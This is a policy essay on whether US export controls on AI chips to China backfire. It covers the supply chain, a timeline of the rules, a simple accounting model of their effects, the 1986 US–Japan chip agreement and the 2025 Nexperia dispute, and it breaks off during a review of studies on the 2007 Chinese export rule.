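# Do US export controls on AI chips backfire? How chip markets respond to government restrictions

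## The controls, the chip supply chain and the argument that they backfire

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used in data centres to build and run artificial intelligence models, and of the machines that make such chips. These export controls require sellers to get a government licence, which the government often refuses, before shipping listed goods or technology to a particular country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces the aim of the controls to September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in AI and similar technologies.

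Four years later, analysts still disagree about whether the controls serve that aim. Critics argue that they backfire because China, cut off from American chips, builds its own and ends up with a stronger industry than it would otherwise have had. Supporters answer that China is badly short of computing power and would be much further ahead without the controls.

### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip passes through many companies before it is used, starting with the one that designs it. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs its chips but owns no chip factory. It had an estimated 90 percent of the world market for AI chips in early 2025, according to Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, designs the Ascend, the leading Chinese alternative.

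The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the most advanced foundry in the world, and SMIC, which the Chinese state partly owns, is the most advanced in China. The foundry prints circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies, each carrying a processor's circuits. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres; a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. In December 2025 SMIC could not manufacture chips on a node more advanced than 7 nanometres, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Nvidia last used that node for the A100, a chip from 2020.

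Foundries buy their machines from toolmakers, mainly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The hardest machine to replace uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for more than $100 million each. SMIC was due to receive its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under US pressure, as the historian Chris Miller recounts in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

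A processor die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor that feeds it data fast enough to keep it running. South Korean and American companies have long dominated the wider memory business, and ChangXin Memory Technologies is the main Chinese challenger. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro mount the finished chips in machines. Resellers sell those machines to smaller buyers, and cloud companies install them in data centres and rent out the computing time.

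A Chinese company that wants computing power can import chips under licence, buy Chinese ones, buy smuggled ones, or rent time on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without any hardware entering China. US law reaches much of the chip supply chain outside the United States through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the controls to goods that companies abroad make with US technology or equipment. The rule bars TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei.

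### What computing power is for

Computing power here means the performance of each chip times the number of chips. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that could do the same work. A country with worse chips can in principle keep up by making more of them, but the number it needs grows with the performance gap. McGuire calculated from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that Nvidia's best chip would be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from about five times in 2025.

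Developers first need computing power to train a model, which means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. According to McGuire, the computation used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of about 4.2 each year since 2018.

They need it again to run the model, a step called inference, because every answer to every user takes some computation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, it suffered outages and stopped taking new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran out of computing capacity. Miller judged in July 2025 that the controls had done little to hold back the quality of Chinese models but might have limited how widely Chinese companies could offer them, though press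 reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips sat unused made this harder to judge. A year later, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary critical of the controls, put Chinese models months behind the American frontier and attributed the gap to the shortage of computing power.

### The rules since 2019

The rules have expanded "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note on the newest rule.

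| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The US puts Huawei on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence |
| October 2022 | BIS bars sales to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, and of advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted to fit the 2022 rule |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory |
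| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which sorts the whole world into three tiers of access to AI chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | BIS opens a licensing route for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which President Trump had announced in December 2025 |
| November 2026 | BIS requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule |

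According to BIS (2026), the last of these closes a gap that let companies access over a network the same chips they could not import.

The rules cover both chips and the machines used to make them. Banning Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but the restrictions on machines limit how many chips anyone in China can make for those customers. Much of the dispute about whether the controls backfire is over which effect is larger.

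### The argument that the controls backfire

The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The fullest written versions come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank: ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from May 2025, and Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. Put together, their argument runs like this:

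1. Chinese companies used to depend on American chips. Huang puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at nearly 95 percent when President Biden took office, in AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). Chinese developers wrote their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.
2. The controls made that supply unreliable. Castro points out that nobody can build a billion-dollar business on technology that the next change of rules may take away.
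3. Buyers therefore turned to Chinese suppliers, and above all to Huawei, which Castro describes as "protected from foreign competition". By May 2025 Nvidia's share had fallen to 50 percent, according to Huang.
4. The new orders pay for research and factories, and the Chinese state adds money of its own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this the central link: Huawei was investing anyway, but a US-made shortage gives it a bigger market and so a reason to invest more.
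5. American companies meanwhile lose the sales that fund their next generation of chips.
6. In time Chinese chips become good enough to sell elsewhere, and other countries build their AI industries on them.

Huang made the last point on an earnings call in 2025, just after Nvidia had written off $4.5 billion of chips it could no longer ship to China. The Stack's *Nvidia's Huang comes out swinging on US China export controls* quotes him as saying that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia revenue soars, Huang laments China export controls* quotes him as saying on the same call that the restrictions "have spurred China's innovation and scale".

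Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake and has lobbied against the controls. Castro is ITIF's president, so the two ITIF texts count as one source. None of this makes the argument wrong, and its proponents concede quite a lot. Castro grants that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept weaker technology. ITIF wants to keep the controls on chipmaking machines because, it argues, it is easier "to control the fishing rod than the fish". Even The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* acknowledges that US policy "bought time".

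### The case that the controls work

Miller, Allen and McGuire all start by asking what would have happened without the controls. Miller thinks SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had got the machines it wanted. Allen notes that before 2022 Chinese firms spent nearly as much on data centres as American firms and published nearly as many highly cited papers, and thinks it entirely possible that an unrestricted China would lead in AI by now. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the company's problem and that money never had been.

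McGuire argues that Huawei, the critics' main example, is evidence that the controls are working. Even on assumptions far more generous to Huawei than any public estimate, McGuire estimates that the company would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and 2 percent by 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* compares Huawei with all its American competitors and arrives at less than 1 percent.

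The claim about lost American revenue is also disputed, because since 2022 Nvidia has sold every chip that TSMC could make for it. A chip that did not go to China went to another customer, usually an American one, which Allen counts as a second benefit of the controls. This argument seems right for chips that Nvidia can sell anywhere. It does not cover chips already built specially for China, such as those in the 2025 write-off, and it would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

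*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), says that Xi Jinping's policy of self-reliance predates the chip controls and was not caused by them. Figures that ITIF itself cites lend this some support. China's government set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, another of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The first two came before the 2022 controls. But the second came in the year the US added Huawei to its Entity List, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, while the second was only 47 percent larger than the first. These figures are consistent with either view. The safest reading is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway and that the controls may have made it willing to spend more on one.

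### Three claims under one word

People who call the controls a failure may mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

They may mean that the controls leak because smugglers, shell companies and firms that rent out cloud computing restore part of the supply. Hardly anyone denies this. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, explains that factories make chips by the million and anyone can hide them, while chipmaking machines are heavy, few and hard to install without the maker's help. Among supporters of the controls, Miller wrote that the US had enforced its rules much less effectively than most observers expected, and Allen makes preventing large-scale smuggling a condition of success. Still, leaks only weaken the controls, since China would remain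 short of chips even if it recovered half of what it lost.

A bolder claim is that the controls speed up domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips, memory and machines with Chinese ones. Huang, ITIF, Shivakumar and colleagues, and both Brookings commentaries make this claim. FDD rejects the idea that the controls are the cause, and McGuire doubts that the resulting substitution is significant.

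The boldest claim is that the controls leave the United States worse off on balance. Establishing this requires adding up the effects on China's computing power, American revenue, the spread of CUDA and the market in other countries, then comparing the total with what would have happened without the controls. Castro and ITIF make this claim about chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports a version of it from people who favour looser rules, who argue that Washington does better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software, but the article itself disagrees. Shivakumar and colleagues do not go as far as ITIF. They think it makes sense to keep the most advanced technology from China, but call the controls "a short-term palliative" that needs to be accompanied by support for the US chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining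 chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and not only because of smuggling, but they could fail in this way without harming the United States.

An export control backfires, in the strict sense, only if China ends up with more of the controlled capability than it would have had without the control. Leaks make this less likely. Every smuggled Nvidia chip fills an order that might have gone to Huawei, so a very leaky control gives Chinese chipmakers little protection from competition. A critic who argues both that the chips get through anyway and that the ban has created a captive market for Huawei has to say how much of each is happening.

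### Adding up the effects

The first-order effect of a control is what happens if nobody changes behaviour: the goods do not arrive. Second-order effects follow when sellers, buyers and governments respond. A simple account puts them together, in H100-equivalents per year:

*change in China's computing power = − D + R + S + E*

D is denied imports, the chips China would have bought legally without the control. R is rerouted supply, which China gets by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or buying versions redesigned to fit the limits. S is extra domestic output, and E is the extra work Chinese engineers get out of their chips because chips are scarce.

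R cannot normally exceed D. Rerouted chips replace purchases that buyers would otherwise have made openly, and they usually cost more, so buyers have no reason to want more chips than they would have bought at the ordinary price. Even if R equals D, the two cancel and China is only back where it started. For a real backfire, S + E must exceed D − R.

One exception is that the control itself might make Chinese buyers want more chips, by persuading the leadership that chips are strategic. Miller raises the possibility that state-owned firms bought chips for political reasons and left them idle, but calls the evidence weak. Idle chips would raise R without giving China much usable computing power.

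S counts only the extra output that the controls cause. If Huawei's output rises from 100 to 300 but would have reached 250 without the controls, S is 50. S can also be negative, because controls on machines may hold Chinese output below the level it would otherwise have reached. The US has applied controls on chips and machines together since 2022, and whether S is positive or negative for the whole package is an open question.

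E is limited in a different way, because an efficiency gain multiplies whatever hardware is left. If the control leaves China with three quarters of the chips it would have had, after rerouting and substitution, its engineers need to get a third more work from each chip to break even. If it leaves China with half, they need to get twice as much. Only gains caused by scarcity count toward E. Allen cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that better methods were already tripling what developers everywhere could do with a given amount of computation each year. Allen adds that DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could apply them to far more chips. In that case, E is positive for China, but the gap with the United States may not narrow at all.

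### Why the date of the crossover matters

The four terms take effect at different times. Denial starts the day a rule comes into force, while a new chip factory takes years to build. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern. The control denies China 100 units a year, and rerouting restores 30. Domestic output starts slowly and then climbs, while efficiency gains level off at 10.

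| Year | Denied (D) | Rerouted (R) | Extra output (S) | Efficiency (E) | Change that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −70 | −70 |
| 2 | −100 | 30 | 5 | 5 | −60 | −130 |
| 3 | −100 | 30 | 15 | 10 | −45 | −175 |
| 4 | −100 | 30 | 35 | 10 | −25 | −200 |
| 5 | −100 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 | −200 |
| 6 | −100 | 30 | 90 | 10 | +30 | −170 |
| 7 | −100 | 30 | 120 | 10 | +60 | −110 |
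| 8 | −100 | 30 | 150 | 10 | +90 | −20 |
| 9 | −100 | 30 | 180 | 10 | +120 | +100 |

An analyst with accurate figures for this imaginary China will report in year 3 that the control works and in year 7 that it has backfired. China's yearly supply overtakes the no-control path in year 6, but its running total does so only in year 9. If chips wear out or become obsolete after four years, so that only the last four years' supply counts, the crossover comes in year 7.

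Small changes in the assumptions change these dates considerably. If denied imports grow by 20 units a year because demand for AI chips keeps rising, and rerouting stays at 30 percent of them, the yearly figure turns positive only in year 9, after a cumulative loss of 412 units. Supporters of the controls expect roughly this. Allen and McGuire both argue that the controls have a greater effect over time, because American chips keep improving while SMIC stays near the same node.

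Whether a control is still worthwhile if it backfires late depends on when computing power matters most. Someone who accepts every number in the table could still want the control if they expect AI to transform economies and armies within five years, but not if they expect a contest of several decades. According to Brookings' 2026 commentary, the analyst Timothy B. Lee made this point about the diffusion rule, which looked to Lee "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years".

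A policy reversal worsens the control's net effect for the United States. If Washington lifts the control in year 5, denied imports fall to zero, but the Chinese factories that the control prompted remain, as do the engineers who learned to run them.

### How a closed market could raise Chinese output

The rising S column is based on learning by doing, an old idea in economics that producers get better at making a thing by making a lot of it. In a chip factory, much of the gain comes from yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. Engineers find the causes of defects one at a time, and they need volume to do so. In a common model, unit cost falls by a fixed fraction each time total output to date doubles. If that fraction were 20 percent, a factory that had made eight times its initial batch would have doubled its total output three times, and its unit cost would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8,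 or about half, of what it was.

A newcomer normally struggles to get started because customers choose the better product, so it doesn't get the practice it needs. When Nvidia had 95 percent of the market, few Chinese companies had a reason to put up with Huawei's early chips. Without Nvidia, they have no choice. Their orders give the foundry its volume, and their programmers find the faults in Huawei's software and write the tools that CUDA users take for granted. This software work may matter as much as the manufacturing.

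China has protected a domestic industry before. In the early 2000s its authorities refused Visa and Mastercard licences for domestic card payments, although the local network, UnionPay, was plainly worse. According to Brookings, UnionPay was as good as the foreign networks by the time Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction there in 2024. This shows that a protected home market can produce a strong competitor. It also counts against part of the backfire argument, because Beijing closed that market without an American embargo to prompt it, and might have done the same for AI chips. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese authorities kept their companies from buying it, and Nvidia had not sold one in China by mid-May 2026. Brookings attributes this partly to the lesson Beijing drew from earlier American reversals. It is hard to tell whether Beijing would have protected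 its chip market anyway, only later.

Demand alone is not enough either, because if a factory lacks machines or memory, more orders raise prices and lengthen queues without adding many chips. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Huawei then had more customers than it could serve, so it would have learned little from further protection against Nvidia.

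### Why this market is hard to forecast

Early judgments of the controls now look wrong. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls in the Cold War and today, quotes press reports that called the sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow" that left the company "crippled". But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

The effects of export controls are hard to predict partly because so many parties can respond to them. A forecaster has to guess what Nvidia, TSMC, the memory makers, the toolmakers of three countries, hundreds of resellers and at least two governments will each do, and how they will react to one another. The officials who wrote the October 2022 rule knew the chips well, but they assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new one for China, and Nvidia had a version that met the limits almost at once.

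The responses also take very different lengths of time. A smuggler can reroute a shipment in weeks, but designing a chip or building a factory takes years. Early data therefore show mostly denial and leaks, and are a poor guide to substitution, which determines whether a control backfires.

Much of the activity is also secret. Smugglers hide what they do, and Chinese chipmakers have reason to conceal how well or badly they are doing. For 2025, McGuire found that the Commerce Department put China's output at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 for Huawei alone. The controls may make the activity even harder to observe. Shivakumar and colleagues report that American and allied chip companies can no longer follow China's chip industry as closely because they have lost business there.

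Finally, governments change the rules in response to how others react to them. In April 2025 the US stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, after DeepSeek's success had shown what Chinese developers could do. In July the US said it would license the H20, and the Chinese authorities then told Chinese companies not to buy it. A forecast made in March 2025 could have been right about the chip and Chinese demand for it without predicting any of these three decisions.

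## Two interventions outside AI: the 1986 US–Japan chip agreement and Nexperia in 2025

Critics of the AI chip controls often argue that governments cannot foresee how a chip market will respond to intervention. Two interventions in markets for non-AI chips test that claim. In 1986 the United States got Japan to raise the price of its memory chips. In 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars.

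### What the United States wanted from Japan

American companies' share of the market for DRAM, the working memory in a computer, fell from 70 to 20 percent between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 percent, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996). Demand for computers dipped in 1985, and by the middle of that year a 256-kilobit DRAM chip that had cost $31 in early 1984 cost $3. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM, and Mostek went bankrupt. Only two American companies still made DRAM to sell to other companies: Texas Instruments and Micron, then a small firm in Boise, Idaho.

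The chipmakers blamed Japanese dumping, which in US trade law means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. Irwin doubts this. Japanese companies were also losing money and laying off staff, and imports from Japan fell from 23.6 percent of US DRAM purchases in 1984 to 13.5 percent in 1985. But the Commerce Department found dumping, and Japan settled to avoid heavy duties.

The two governments reached a deal on 30 July 1986. Japan agreed to stop dumping chips in the United States and, in vaguer terms, to help prevent dumping elsewhere. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would supply slightly more than 20 percent of Japan's chip market within five years, up from 8.5 percent at the time.

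### How a price floor became a production cut

Japanese exporters sent their cost data to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum US price for each company every quarter. The department based the first minimums on old production data, and by late September the US price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled. The department lowered the minimums for the next quarter.

The chips stayed cheap outside the United States, so people smuggled them in. Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them across the border. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, and a price gap of $2 per chip made one trip worth more than $40,000. Motorola brought chips in legally by buying unpackaged dies from Toshiba, assembling them in Malaysia and importing them under its own name.

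Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had to make the deal work but had no legal power to set prices, so it reduced supply. In February 1987 it told companies to cut output by 10 percent, and it could delay export licences for those that refused. The US government thought this was too slow. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, after which Japanese companies followed MITI's instructions more closely. By the end of the agreement's first year, dumping had stopped in the United States and mostly stopped elsewhere.

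### Who gained and who paid

The price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, in an industry where prices normally fall. A boom in computer sales caused part of the rise, and the production cuts caused some of the rest. By then the cuts had also reduced investment in new factories.

The price floor let the sellers, most of them Japanese, keep the extra money that the US Treasury would have collected from duties. Market analysts put Japanese companies' 1988 profits on one-megabit DRAM alone at $1.2 billion, money the companies could spend on research and better products. The cuts may also have taught the companies to act together, because US prices stayed well above the official floors even after MITI relaxed its controls in 1989.

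American computer makers paid for much of this. Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott in which American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion, a net loss to the United States of about $940 million. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the price of a $600 computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. That looks high given Irwin's prices. At an extra $1.30 per chip, the computer would need about 77 chips to add $100, though some buyers may have paid far more per chip at the height of the shortage.

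DRAM brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But none of the American companies that had left the DRAM business came back. Several of them backed a joint venture called US Memories, which collapsed in January 1990, partly because other big buyers such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips.

The new entrants were Korean. The agreement covered only Japanese exporters, so Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai could sell at the higher world price without a price floor or output limit. Irwin writes that this "accelerated" their entry, which suggests they would have entered anyway, but later. By the time Irwin's study appeared, Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer, and Micron had filed a new dumping complaint, this time against Korean chips.

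The price floors also covered EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off, but EPROM prices did not jump in 1988. Intel, AMD and other American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese producers had too little of the market to push prices up. The effect of the price floors depended on how many other suppliers buyers had.

Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, a year later than envisaged in the side letter, then slipped back to about 18 percent in mid-1993. Irwin attributes the rise to pressure from MITI and the greater presence of American companies in Japan.

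### Where economists disagree

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, judged that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry because it ignored learning by doing. A floor tied to current cost stops a chipmaker from selling its first chips at a loss to build volume. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, which gave Japanese companies that used chips an advantage over foreign rivals.

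Irwin's verdict is milder. He argues that the American industry recovered because it left memory for microprocessors and custom chips, and that the agreement had little to do with it. The Clinton administration claimed that the agreement had helped save the industry. Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* reports this claim and rejects it. Irwin does cite one study that offers the agreement's defenders some support. It found that American chipmakers' shares rose unusually on several days when news of the trade measures came out, so investors evidently expected some benefit.

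Andrew Dick, an economist whose comment appears with Irwin's chapter, accepts Irwin's facts but thinks the chipmakers gained less than Irwin supposes, because their protection did not last. Japan stopped monitoring prices in other countries after a trade panel ruled against the practice in 1988, and American computer makers got the US price floors removed in 1991.

### Who saw it coming

Before the deal, economists at the White House budget office, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Justice Department feared that it would lead to a worldwide cartel, with governments fixing prices and sharing out markets. This account comes from Irwin, who worked at the Council, one of the offices that had doubts, in 1986 and 1987. But the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War*, written outside the government early in the dispute, also described the result as an international cartel.

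The chipmakers insisted that the deal cover other countries because they expected a price floor in the United States alone to make the country a "high-price island" and send cheap Japanese chips into their other markets.

Computer makers had the most to lose from the agreement, but they did not organise effective opposition until 1989. Their trade association had supported the original complaint about access to the Japanese market, and its members mistook the high dumping duties for a bargaining tool.

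Irwin does not mention anyone who predicted the Korean gains, although high prices attract new producers in most industries. Not everyone regarded those gains as a failure. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, argued at the time that the agreement had encouraged new suppliers to enter the memory market, which mattered to anyone worried about depending on Japan.

### Nexperia in 2025

Nexperia makes basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It used to belong to the Dutch company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned most of it since 2019. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, most of which are cut into chips and packaged in Asia. About 70 percent of its shipments used to come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

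The US and Dutch governments both took action affecting Nexperia within two days. Wingtech was on the US Entity List, but the restrictions did not cover Nexperia until BIS issued its Affiliates Rule. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any business it owns by at least half, so that listed companies cannot buy controlled goods through subsidiaries. The Dutch government had separate concerns. On 18 September it began to receive reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and patents to a company he controlled outside the group, and that there were advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites.

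Most of the dates below come from Karremans (2025), in *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, a letter to parliament from Vincent Karremans, then the Dutch economic affairs minister.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule |
| 30 September | Karremans issues an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before |
| 1–2 October | Other Nexperia directors go to a court in Amsterdam, which suspends Zhang |
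| 4 October | China imposes export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites |
| 10 November | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year, as part of a US–China trade truce |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends the Dutch order |

The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order was meant to keep Nexperia's chips available in an emergency, and regular production was supposed to continue.

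Four days later European customers could not get the chips. Nexperia's European factories make only semi-finished products (DutchNews.nl, 2025), and the finished ones were in China. In written answers to parliament, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Karremans (2025) said that China had imposed a licence requirement rather than the export ban newspapers had reported, but warned that production lines in Europe and elsewhere would stop if exports did not resume. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Dutch MPs later wrote that factories around the world had stood idle. Supplies partly resumed in early November, when China eased the controls for civilian goods.

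It is unclear how much of this to blame on the United States. American officials had raised Nexperia with the Dutch in June, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Karremans denies that US officials had any part in the Dutch order, and says the earlier talks were mainly about the harm the coming US rule might do to Nexperia. Karremans also calls the order one of the reasons for China's response, so there may have been others.

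It is also unclear whether the Dutch government foresaw that response. Karremans told parliament that officials had considered various scenarios and their likelihood, and had designed the order so that it would not affect normal production or exports. In November MPs asked whether officials had anticipated disruption from the Chinese factories. Karremans replied in December that they had thought about possible consequences, but declined to elaborate, partly to protect company information. Officials may have missed the risk or accepted it. IO+'s *Netherlands and Nexperia*, a commentary from a Dutch technology site, called China's reaction "predictable", but it appeared after China had reacted.

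### Nexperia a year later

As of late 2026, Nexperia is in practice two companies. The Dutch side has lost control of the Chinese subsidiaries and has arranged for Tata Electronics to make and package some of its chips in India. The Chinese side began looking for other sources of wafers at the end of 2025 and has restarted work at Dongguan, as Yicai Global reported in September.

Both sides have gone to court. A Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and others, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations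 and the amount claimed, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the US rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

For several weeks, the Dutch order clearly failed to keep chips available. It may have done better at keeping technology in Europe. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025) reports Karremans's argument that the European wafer production would soon have gone without the order. It also reports that most MPs accepted that crucial knowledge was at risk, though they thought he might have handled the matter differently. But the court suspended Zhang at the request of Nexperia's own directors, and that ruling might have been enough to keep the technology in Europe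 without the order.

Of the results, the second supply chain in China looks most like a backfire. Karremans had wanted to preserve a mutual dependence in which Europe made the wafers and Asia finished the chips, and the Chinese side now relies less on European wafers. But China might have ended up with its own supply chain anyway if Zhang was already moving technology and production out of the group, as the Dutch government says.

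### How far the comparison reaches

Both interventions had serious unintended effects, but that does not mean they defeated their own purpose. The 1986 agreement met both of its stated aims, though one of them late, and at a high cost to American computer makers. That cost was foreseeable, and government economists had worried about a cartel. But the trade negotiators wanted a deal that satisfied the chipmakers, and the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 for action against Japan if talks failed, so a better forecast would probably not have changed the decision.

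The Korean companies are the closest parallel to what critics expect of Huawei, since a restriction on one group of sellers helped another. But the agreement did not stop Samsung from buying chipmaking machines, whereas the United States has restricted sales to China of both chips and the machines that make them. The Korean case therefore supports the critics' argument about controls on chips alone better than their argument about controls on chips and machines together.

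China's retaliation over Nexperia is less relevant to AI chips. It worked because most of Nexperia's finished chips came from one Chinese plant. China has no similar control over the production of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on a Taiwanese foundry and mostly on Korean and American memory. China can still retaliate through other goods, as it did in the Nexperia case against European carmakers who had no part in the dispute.

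These two cases are also well known largely because they caused trouble. An intervention that went to plan would have drawn much less attention, so these cases cannot show how often restrictions end up helping the companies they target, which would require evidence on many companies.

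## Chinese firms cut off since 2007: what the statistical studies found

Economists have used Chinese customs, tax and patent records to measure what happened to thousands of companies after a US export control cut them off from American goods. The studies cover Chinese industry in general, not AI chips, but they are relevant to the critics' claims that companies denied American technology do more research of their own and that Chinese suppliers take over business that American suppliers lose.

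### The 2007 rule as an experiment

In July 2006 BIS published a draft rule meant to keep American goods with both civilian and military uses away from the Chinese armed forces. The draft covered 77 product categories, mostly machinery, electronics and instruments. After companies commented, BIS and other agencies considered each product's military value, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. They dropped 18 categories, and controls on the other 59 took effect in June 2007.

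*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of Chinese manufacturers. The first had imported at least one of the 59 controlled categories before 2007. The second had imported at least one of the 18 dropped categories and none of the controlled ones. Both groups relied on specialised foreign goods that BIS had at first meant to restrict.

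Patenting was rising fast all over China, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate the rule's effect. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024). Economists account for this growth with a method called difference-in-differences. If companies under the rule went from 100 patents a year to 180, for example, while comparison companies went from 100 to 140, economists would subtract the comparison group's rise of 40 from the rise of 80 and attribute the remaining 40 patents to the rule.

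This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but Liu and colleagues found that the gap between the groups in research and patenting was steady in the years before 2007.

### What the importers did

Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries' exporters did not make up the loss. (They did better with chipmaking machines, whose exports from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose after later US restrictions, as Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found.)

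Exports fell more than the rule required. American exporters needed a licence only if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. But many could not work out which Chinese companies had military ties, so they stopped selling as a precaution.

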